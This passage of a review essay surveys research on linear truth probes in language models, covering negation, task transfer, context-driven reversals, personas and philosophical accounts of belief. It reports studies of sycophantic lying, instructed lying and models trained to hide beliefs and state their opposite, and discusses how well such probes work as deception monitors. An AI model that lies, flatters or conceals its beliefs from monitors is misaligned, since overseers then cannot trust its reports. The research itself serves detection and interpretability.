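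With plain statements only, the difference in means is 2(t_G + t_P). With negated statements only, it is 2(t_G − t_P). The sum of these two vectors contains only truth, and their difference contains only its companion. The formula also predicts when a probe trained on plain statements will fail. Its reading of negated statements separates true from false in proportion to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

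If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe will call true statements false.

### Nine tasks at every layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used nine kinds of statement and trained probes at every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026).

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
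| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany (shortened). |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | The same, with a list of five |
| Counting for two countries | The same, with a list of six and a count for each country |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
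| Arithmetic, two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Arithmetic, three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for single facts was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe began to work on both kinds of fact.

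This is roughly what the formula predicts. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G only about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. After that, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share shrank. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, a probe for plain statements should reverse at layer 7, be useless at layer 12 and work in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing, not a general fact about how models represent truth.

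The researchers call what the early probes detect a surface feature, but it could also be a legitimate feature of another kind. By layer 7 the model may represent that Paris and France belong together, with only later layers taking the "not" into account. An atomist can say that the early and later probes found different features and that researchers gave both the same name.

A different problem was that probes trained on easier tasks did worse on harder ones. A probe trained on counting two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The score dropped as soon as the list had three cities, when checking whether two cities both fit was no longer enough. Probes trained on one arithmetic operation transferred well to simple facts (an average of 0.96 at layer 25) but did much worse on problems with two or three operations.

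Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions. If a model can't compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) in a single pass, a probe has no judgment of the statement's truth to detect, and the probe's failure reveals little about how the model represents truth. The harder statements are also longer.

Instructions also changed the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. In a control experiment that kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions closely resembled the originals. After "Answer:", the model is about to say yes or no, so the probe may be detecting the coming reply.

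In tests on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that negation and a change of source still make truth probes perform worse, while a change between formal and informal language mostly doesn't.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Their statements were true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by observation, by logic, within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or in ethics. They added two kinds of lying:

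- *Sycophantic lying.* The model answers a science question, then sees it again with a short biography of an expert who prefers another answer. If the model switches, its new answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the expert prefers the model's original answer.
- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements are now what the user expects, so true statements count as lies.

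Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score that far below chance suggests that the probe partly detected literal truth, because its training labels were reversed relative to literal truth.

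In the sycophancy result, the probe may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie because the expert had changed the model's belief. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was uncertain or its first answer was wrong, which fits persuasion. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. That doesn't rule out persuasion, since people also abandon correct answers when an expert disagrees.

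A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it. This is true if a general direction is any direction that separates true from false in every dataset, but it doesn't follow that the model has a general truth feature. Suppose that true and false examples differ only along a direction f in the factual dataset, and only along a perpendicular direction s in the sycophancy dataset. A probe with the weights f + s would classify both datasets perfectly, even if nothing in the model combines f and s.

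Even s may have little to do with lying. In the sycophancy data, the model's answer counts as a lie exactly when the expert disagrees with what the model said before, so a probe could classify every example correctly by detecting the disagreement.

### What predicts whether a probe transfers

Ying and colleagues found that the cosine similarity of two probes' weight vectors, which researchers often use to compare probes, is misleading. Probes for definitions and for empirical facts had a similarity near zero, yet a probe for definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of them, so most of each weight vector has almost no effect on the probe's output.

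They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity of w_A and w_B = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Across pairs of datasets, this predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The number is less surprising given that the formula is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and gets nearly every label right, so a probe whose readings agree with it will too. The measure also requires a probe trained on labels from the new domain, so it can't be used to anticipate problems with a kind of lie that nobody has collected yet. Its main value is to show that truth directions at right angles may still give much the same readings.

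### Directions of every degree of generality

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions ranging from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. They tested this with the two erasure methods described earlier, nullspace projection and LEACE.

Nullspace projection with probes trained on all domains gave five orthogonal general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider-trading benchmark, and the other four also worked across domains. The researchers then removed these and other shared directions and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions worked in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

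The researchers then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still classified their own kind of truth perfectly and transferred to some others, but failed on some kinds that the earlier probes had handled. To summarise the pattern, they fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts shared by different sets of domains. The largest parts were shared by three to six domains, rather than by all of them or specific to one.

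The evidence is stronger for the general directions on this spectrum than for the specific ones. A direction that separates true from false statements in only one dataset may track a quirk of that dataset instead of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced spurious cues. Testing the specific directions on a second set of statements by a different writer would show which ones still separate true from false.

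### Why the general direction steers the wrong way

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised the log odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds by 5% and cutting them by 7%.

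One reason is that the general direction is a mixture. Ying and colleagues found that the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm on these questions than the general one. Suppose that steering along a factual direction f changes the score by +0.05, and steering equally far along a sycophancy direction s changes it by −0.15 (a number chosen for illustration). Steering along their mixture, (f + s)/√2, changes it by (0.05 − 0.15)/√2, or −0.07. The mixture loses little accuracy when used for reading, because factual questions hardly vary along s, but steering adds the s part to every question, even when no one is flattering an expert.

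The probes are also what Pahde and colleagues call filters, so they don't necessarily point in the direction the model's activations move when a statement changes from false to true.

The effective domain-specific directions mostly lowered the probability of the wrong answer, whereas the general direction raised the probability of both answers, especially the wrong one. This would happen if the general direction spread the model's probability more evenly across possible names or dates, since an unlikely answer has more room to rise on a logarithmic scale. That would also explain why the general direction did the most harm (−0.11) where the model had been most confident of the correct answer.

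### What post-training does to truth directions

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual, logical and similar statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

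The explanation is speculative, because nobody has shown that moving the directions back would reduce sycophancy. The size of the effect also depends on the probe. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

*Social Priors* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used the method of Bürger and colleagues to find a truth direction in Qwen3-32B before any finetuning. That direction still separated true from false statements in all 15 models of a finetuning experiment, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. But these were plain true and false statements. Further training could leave the direction intact for such statements while changing how it relates to sycophancy, so both results may be right.

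### Correctness or the answer the model prefers

Most of these probes might track the model's own preference among answers, as *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper defines the mass of an answer as the total probability of all the texts in which the model would give that answer, so "52" and "The result is 52" count together. For multiple-choice questions, it uses the model's scores for the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

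Correct answers usually have the most probability mass, so the researchers looked for questions on which a wrong answer had more. They trained one probe on pairs in which the model assigned more probability to the correct answer, and another on pairs in which it assigned more to the wrong one. Both probes learned from the same kind of label, "correct" or "wrong". The researchers then used each probe to choose answers to new questions, and compared the results with a baseline that used the average log-probability of the words in each answer. In all twelve combinations of four models and three benchmarks, the first probe did better than the baseline and the second did worse.

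They also trained probes to predict which of two answers the model preferred, without any correctness labels. In one version, both answers were wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly on ARC-Challenge, a science exam with four options per question.

| How the answers were scored | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the words | 50.0 | 65.4 |
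| Probe for the model's preference, trained on clear preferences | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| Probe for the model's preference, trained only on wrong answers | 78.0 | 83.3 |

A probe can therefore look like an excellent detector of correct answers without ever having seen one.

Steering gave a similar result. Yu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B by adding the average difference between its activations for correct and wrong answers. The answer the model already preferred gained more, whether it was correct or wrong.

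These experiments show that preference is a strong signal, but they don't show that correctness is absent. Suppose c is the part of the activation that depends on correctness and m is the part that depends on preference. The difference in means is then proportional to c + m when the model prefers the correct answer in every training pair, and to c − m when it always prefers the wrong one. Neither set of pairs can separate the two parts, and the probes will reverse whenever m is larger than c. The steering vector came only from questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, so it can't separate them either.

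As with negation, the remedy is to add the two vectors, which gives 2c. Researchers could then test whether 2c still picks out correct answers. Yu and colleagues found that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions when projected onto a plane, which suggests that c is small. However, they chose the plane to capture as much of the variation as possible, so the projection could leave out a small c altogether.

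The results on school mathematics problems suggest that the probes detect something besides the model's preference. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe trained where the model preferred wrong answers still chose the correct answer on 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for the other probe. A probe that had learned only to favour unlikely answers should have done much worse.

The likelihood of the text also cannot explain the results for negated statements. In Marks and Tegmark's data, false negated statements tend to be more likely text than true ones, yet in later layers Poulis and colleagues' probe for plain facts classifies negated statements correctly. A defender of Yu and colleagues could reply that the model would still answer "true" rather than "false" if asked about the statement. The probe would then track the model's answer, which is arguably what people hoped to find. *Not One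 Belief* (2026) is consistent with this interpretation, since its truth probe's output changes with the answer the model keeps.

The preference account could also explain why probes miss sycophantic lies. The model produced both the sycophantic and the honest answers itself, so it presumably preferred each answer at the time, and a probe for preference would hardly distinguish them. Researchers could test this with Ying and colleagues' data by comparing the probabilities of the two sets of answers.

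### Whether activations hold more than the answer

Interest in truth probes comes largely from the hope that a model's activations hold knowledge that its answers don't. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, note that probes tend to be more accurate than models' outputs, and that some researchers took this as evidence that models lie. They found that the two can disagree without the model lying, often because the probe is better calibrated on answers the model is uncertain about.

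Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue that activations contain more information about correctness than models use in their answers. They computed the average difference in activations between correct and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used this direction to choose answers to new questions. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80% with the direction and 48% with the average log-probability of the answer's words. But the advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. When the direction chose among five answers the model had written to each trivia question, 35.3% were right, compared with 36.0% when the model took its most likely next token at every step. A perfect choice among the five would have scored 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since the written answers were longer and more varied than those used to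 compute the direction.

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the gain on ARC-Challenge. Yu and colleagues' probe for preference scored 79% on the same benchmark with a closely related model, so the direction may only have recovered the answer the model would have given if shown the options. The gain on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, is harder to explain this way. Directions from 50 of its own questions were 72% to 81% accurate, while the word baseline scored 29% to 40%. But a direction from ARC-Challenge added only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA in the three smaller models, so much of the gain may come from something specific to TruthfulQA, such as the cautious wording of its correct answers.

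Armstrong and colleagues also found that the directions for different benchmarks were almost at right angles, and they conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in separate parts of the activation space. But they measured the angles with the ordinary cosine, which was also near zero for pairs of probes that Ying and colleagues found to transfer almost perfectly. The transfer results from Armstrong and colleagues are better evidence. The ARC-Challenge direction helped on most other factual questions but made the models 11 to 27 points worse at choosing natural endings for sentences.

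Other recent comparisons find small gains from activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds activations to a detector that already uses the model's output. The AUROC rises by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task, where there was little room for improvement, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improve predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper suggests that this gain is small because whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent it, whereas the model itself determines whether it refuses.

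*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds a case of hidden information. The model has to judge where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's preference between answers scored 0.59, while the proposed answer alone gave no clue. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.54. So activations can hold part of a calculation that doesn't reach the answer. But when models wrote ordinary answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the probes.

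The hardest test uses models that say the opposite of what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked their written reasoning for those beliefs. Activation-based detectors had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but all of them did much worse on these 13. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in the reasoning.

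### What would separate truth from its companions

Atomists can point to the later layers, where one direction separates true from false statements, whether plain or negated, and survives finetuning. But Ying and colleagues found five general directions at right angles to one another, and the one they used for steering slightly reduced accuracy. The overlapping sets of three to six domains fit the view that features form small groups, although the best-known group, truth and polarity, turned out to be temporary. Pluralists can point out that the best direction for detecting falsehoods isn't the best one for correcting them. Holists can cite the effects of instructions and post-training, but so far these show only that the directions move relative to one another, and a direction could move without changing its meaning.

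A better experiment would start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly, so that there is a judgement of truth to find. Researchers would then independently vary whether a statement is true, whether it contains "not", whether the prompt makes it the model's preferred answer, and whether the user expects it. If every combination were equally common, the difference in means for truth would no longer reflect the other three factors. Atomism predicts that this direction will also work on kinds of lie that weren't in the data. If it fails on those but a few directions together succeed, the unit of representation is more likely to be a group of directions.

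Researchers could test the explanation for the general direction's failure by removing the direction's sycophancy component and steering with what remains. If steering then makes correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, the model has a usable general truth direction that the sycophancy data had obscured. If it still makes them relatively less likely, the probe may have learned a combination of signals that the model never combines.

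## Whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes

If a feature has a meaning of its own, its direction should mean the same thing in every text. Most tests of truth probes use isolated statements, but someone monitoring a model has to use the probe in the middle of a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a factuality direction through several conversations, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

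### Opposite day

The researchers used yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply, recorded the activation at that word, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the reply was correct. Because they read both replies to every question, the result doesn't depend on which one the model would have chosen. They summarised the probe's performance with a margin:

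margin = Σ [φ(q, correct reply) − φ(q, wrong reply)]

Here φ is the probe's score for a reply to question q, and the sum is over all questions. The margin is positive when correct replies score higher than incorrect ones and negative when they score lower.

On new questions with no earlier conversation, the probe separated correct from wrong replies cleanly. The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of each real answer. The separation shrank after this instruction and reversed after two worked examples. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. The model complied, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%.

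The probe might therefore have learned which reply the context called for, which is normally the factually correct one. To prevent this, the researchers refitted it on questions asked both plainly and on opposite day, labelling replies by factual correctness in both cases. They used this more robust direction in the conversations that followed.

### Reversals that follow the topic

The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each conversation, the margin for general facts stayed about the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic was negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

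| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the more convincing of the two, because the researchers count "no" as the factual answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?", and that answer is disputed. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little.

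Other conversations suggest that the role the model is playing affects the readings more than the topic does. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When Gemma wrote a science fiction story at the user's request, the readings moved much less, even if the story was about a language model becoming conscious. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid part of the reversal.

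### Two readings of a reversal

On one reading, the direction's meaning changes during the chakras conversation, as holists would expect. It stands for "true" at the start and for something else by the end, at least for claims about chakras.

On the other reading, the direction has always meant "true according to the current role or context", and only the model's state has changed. The word "today" similarly keeps its meaning while referring to a different date each day. Atomists can accept this reading, but they have to give up the label "true", which seemed right only because what is true and what the role accepts are usually the same in short prompts.

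Lampinen and colleagues consider their results consistent with role-play, which is close to the second reading. The comparison of contexts in this table shows that the refitted probe doesn't determine which reading is correct. "Yes" means that the factually correct reply has the property.

| Context | Correct in fact | Accepted by the role | Called for by the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | yes | yes | yes |
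| Opposite day | yes | yes | no |
| After the chakras conversation, general facts | yes | yes | yes |
| After the chakras conversation, chakras | yes | no | no |

The refitted probe learned only from the first two rows, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. Fact and acceptance never differ in those rows, so the probe could have learned either one.

The probe might still be tracking the reply that the context calls for. Let s be +1 for a reply that the context calls for and −1 for any other. Let t be +1 for correct replies and −1 for wrong ones on opposite day, and 0 in every other context. A probe that computes s + 2t classifies all the training data correctly, because a correct reply on opposite day scores −1 + 2 = 1. In the chakras conversation, t is zero, so the probe's output equals s and reverses when s does.

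The second reading has some independent support, since Ying and colleagues' probes for facts about the world also worked on truths within stories. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model might keep track of truth because false statements tend to appear together, so recognising one helps it predict the next. For example, someone who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. But to make such predictions, a model would benefit from representing both whether a claim fits what it has learned and how reliable the current text is, and a probe trained on isolated statements can't distinguish the two.

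### When the same push has the opposite effect

Evidence from steering seems to give mixed support to the first reading. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, just before the model's reply, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing the activation along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". After the consciousness conversation, however, steering still worked in the original direction.

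A direction can keep its meaning even when its effect on the model's answer reverses. On opposite day, a model that becomes more confident that the true answer is "yes" should be more likely to say "no". The chakras conversation may have had a similar effect, since Gemma then answered every chakras question wrongly. The experiment also used a different direction at a different token, so it doesn't show how the model uses the factuality direction.

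### What a premise does to a truth reading

Context can change the probability a probe assigns to a claim without changing the meaning of "true", because new evidence should change how likely a claim is. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put premises before a hypothesis and measured how the probe's output for the hypothesis changed. For example, the premise that December falls in New York's winter should make it less likely that the city's shortest day is in June. In Llama 2 7B, one probe trained without premises assigned hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

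For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed their output about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Neither explanation of the reversals accounts for this well, since random characters don't give a role new opinions. Some of the change is probably error in the probe.

The researchers also compared premises labelled correct in the prompt with premises labelled incorrect. These labels should affect a model that accepts what the prompt asserts, but not one that relies on its own judgement of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned further towards accepting the prompt's assertions, as the second reading would predict for a cooperative assistant.

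One useful experiment changed the premise's activation instead of its wording. In Llama 2 13B, moving an affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction lowered the readings of hypotheses the premise supported and raised the readings of those it contradicted, by at most about ten percentage points. A general disturbance would have moved both sets of readings the same way, so the model seems to use the direction when it draws inferences.

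Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how the direction for truth changes when a relevant passage is added to the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false response from the activation for a true one, with and without the passage. The two resulting vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but they never coincided. They were further apart when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The prompt told the model which response to give, so the vectors may partly represent that instruction rather than truth.

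### Playing Darwin

If the direction means "true according to the role", a model playing Charles Darwin should represent the claim "the luminiferous aether exists" as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* For each persona, they compared false claims that people of the period believed with false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. All the claims are false, so only the persona's acceptance of them varies, which the opposite-day refit couldn't achieve.

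A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the persona every time but barely changed the truth scores. Scores fell for every kind of statement, but least for the beliefs of the persona's era, which still scored close to the other falsehoods. Finetuning on 300 in-character answers also had little effect, raising the scores of those beliefs by 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

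Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. They conclude that what a persona would endorse is represented separately from truth. The near-zero similarity is weak evidence for this, because Ying and colleagues found probes at right angles to each other that gave much the same readings. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe may also have learned to recognise famous discarded theories rather than Darwin's opinion of them. The truth probe's scores are stronger evidence, because they were similar for both kinds of falsehood, at −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements that the persona would have accepted.

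These results count against the simplest version of the second reading, but they don't contradict the chakras result. Darwin's prompt described his era and manner without discussing the aether, whereas the chakras conversation had the model make claims about chakras over several turns. Another difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own replies, which may depend more on its role. But Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference when they moved the statements into the model's turn, so the conversation itself more likely explains the different results. Researchers could check by having "Darwin" argue for the aether over several turns before they take the reading.

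Deeper training had larger effects. A method that trains a model to adopt a character's voice and worldview raised the readings for the period beliefs by 0.12. In another model, which had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad advice, the readings for false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The truth direction also rotated, by an average of about 66 degrees after the character training and 55 degrees in the misaligned model. A new probe could still separate true from false statements in these models, so they kept the distinction even though its direction had moved.

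### Politics and the angle between concepts

Prompted roles have a clearer effect on disputed claims. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They then built a direction for each pair of opposites, such as good–bad, from the model's activations for contrasting words. The cosine similarity between the liberal–conservative and good–bad directions was 0.39 for the liberal persona, −0.47 for the conservative one, and close to zero with no persona.

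This looks like good evidence for holism, since the relations between concepts change with the speaker's outlook. But fixed directions could produce the same angles. Suppose that w_L (liberal) and w_G (good) have length one and stay at right angles, and that the liberal persona also activates "good" whenever it represents something liberal. The measured liberal–conservative direction is then w_L + c·w_G, and its similarity to w_G is

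c / √(1 + c²)

When c = 0.42, the result is 0.39, and when c = −0.53, it is −0.47. So the persona may have changed which features are active together without changing any feature's direction or meaning.

Kozlowski and colleagues also applied fixed truth probes, trained on uncontroversial statements with no persona, to disputed claims on topics such as election integrity and climate change. The readings leaned towards each persona's politics. Perhaps a short prompt can change the probe's reading of a claim the model treats as open, but not of one it treats as settled, such as the existence of the aether.

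### Probes fitted in persona directions

If roles affect what a probe measures, directions that describe roles might help researchers build better probes. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. They then trained deception probes using only each activation's positions along these directions. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a critic.

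For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, and the gains were largest where transfer had been poor. Some did worse than the full-activation probes on the kind of data they were trained on. This suggests that ordinary probes rely partly on quirks of one dataset that the persona directions leave out. But the researchers tested only two small models, and some test sets were tiny (one had 22 examples). Their probes also detect how a model is behaving, not whether a particular claim is true. A monitor could combine them with a probe for truth, and trust a "true" reading less when the model seems to be playing a deceptive character.

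### A test that would separate the readings

The second reading risks being unfalsifiable, because any reversal can be attributed to a change of role. To test it, researchers would have to specify what each role accepts before measuring anything. They could invent several roles, each accepting equal numbers of true and false claims, and tell the model to invert its answers in half of the prompts. Whether a claim is true, whether the role accepts it, and which answer the prompt calls for would then be uncorrelated. If the second reading is right, a probe trained to detect acceptance in some roles should also work in new ones, and in the model's default role as an assistant.

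Successful transfer would show only that the direction can be read the same way, so the test also needs an intervention like Schouten and colleagues' shift of a premise. Researchers would move a claim's activation along the direction, then ask about something that follows from the claim, because a model can change its answer to a yes/no question just to follow an instruction. If the direction keeps its meaning, the same shift should make the model rely more on the claim in every role. If it makes the model rely more on the claim in one role and less in another, even when the prompt doesn't ask for inverted answers, the later layers are using the direction differently and the first interpretation is more likely.

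### Fixed labels in a feature dictionary

Researchers usually give each latent in a feature dictionary a single label. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this label may not stay accurate throughout a conversation. They didn't test dictionaries, but Kozlowski and colleagues used eight latents from a published dictionary in one of their classifiers, and its readings were politically slanted too.

The standard objective for training dictionaries also ignores context. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this objective treats each token's latents as independent of earlier tokens' latents, and assumes that about the same number of latents is needed throughout a text. In the two models studied, the activations needed more dimensions as the text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. With too few latents available, a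 dictionary has to describe similar activations with different sets of latents. The paper's alternative splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and assumes independence only for the new part.

This doesn't show that latents change their meaning. A latent for French should stay active throughout a French document, so its activity at one token helps predict its activity at the next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds this persistence in standard dictionaries. In its example, a latent's earlier activity mostly helped reconstruct later activations along the latent's own direction, as one would expect if its meaning had stayed the same.

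For a latent labelled "true statement", researchers would need to look at what activates it late in conversations and in different roles. If it consistently represents what is true according to the current role, they can add that qualification to the label. If its meaning changes with context, no single label will do, and they would have to work out what it means in each context.

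## Whether a single belief can be attributed on its own

Even a direction that tracked truth in every context wouldn't be enough to identify a belief. A belief combines the attitude of holding something true with a content, such as that Paris is in France. A truth direction could represent only the attitude, so something else in the activations has to represent the content.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains why researchers need to identify both the content a model represents and the model's attitude toward it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the full content is known, the model could believe it, aim for it, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

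People also keep most of their beliefs while they are asleep or thinking about something else. Chalmers calls these beliefs dispositional and says a network would store them in its weights. The network's current judgements would be in its activations, and a truth probe reads only activations.

### Davidson's stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have just one belief, and that an isolated "belief" that didn't cohere with others wouldn't be a belief at all. He reached this conclusion by asking how an interpreter could work out what a stranger means and believes from behaviour alone. If the stranger utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can translate it as "it's raining" only by assuming that the stranger believes it is raining. Meaning and belief have to be worked out together, so the interpreter must start by assuming that the stranger's beliefs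 are mostly true and fit together.

Suppose a truth probe gives a high reading for "Paris is in France", but the model also treats it as true that Paris is in Germany and that France is a cheese. It would be odd to say that this model believes anything about France, even though the English sentence the researcher chose is about France.

Davidson's interpreter can observe only behaviour, though. Chalmers contrasts Davidson with David Lewis, whose interpreter knows every physical fact about the stranger, much as a researcher can inspect every number in a network. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson always approached the nature of belief from the interpreter's position. An atomist can reject that starting point and say that the model's representation of Paris gets its content from the inputs that activate it.

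### What Henry forgot

Even if Davidson is right, people might still gain or lose beliefs one at a time. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) accept that nobody could believe the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. But in folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only where the keys are.

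In folk psychology, a single belief can also lead to a conclusion or an action on its own. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler is lying, and we assume that the question of which one Clouseau used has an answer. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity: beliefs are separate states with meanings, and each can cause other beliefs and actions.

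They then built a small network that seems to have no such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and learned to classify 16 statements as true or false. Eight digits coded each statement's subject and eight coded its predicate.

| Statement | Subject | Predicate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
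| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have eggs (second network only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "cats have legs" and "cats have scales" correctly, though neither was in the training set.

No weight in the network is used only for "dogs have fur." Training adjusted 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, four weights from the hidden units to the output, and a constant for each of the five hidden and output units. "Dogs have fur" activates eight inputs and so uses 32 of the 64 input weights. "Cats have fur" uses 24 of the same 32. Every subject code begins with two 1s, so the eight weights from the first two inputs affect every answer.

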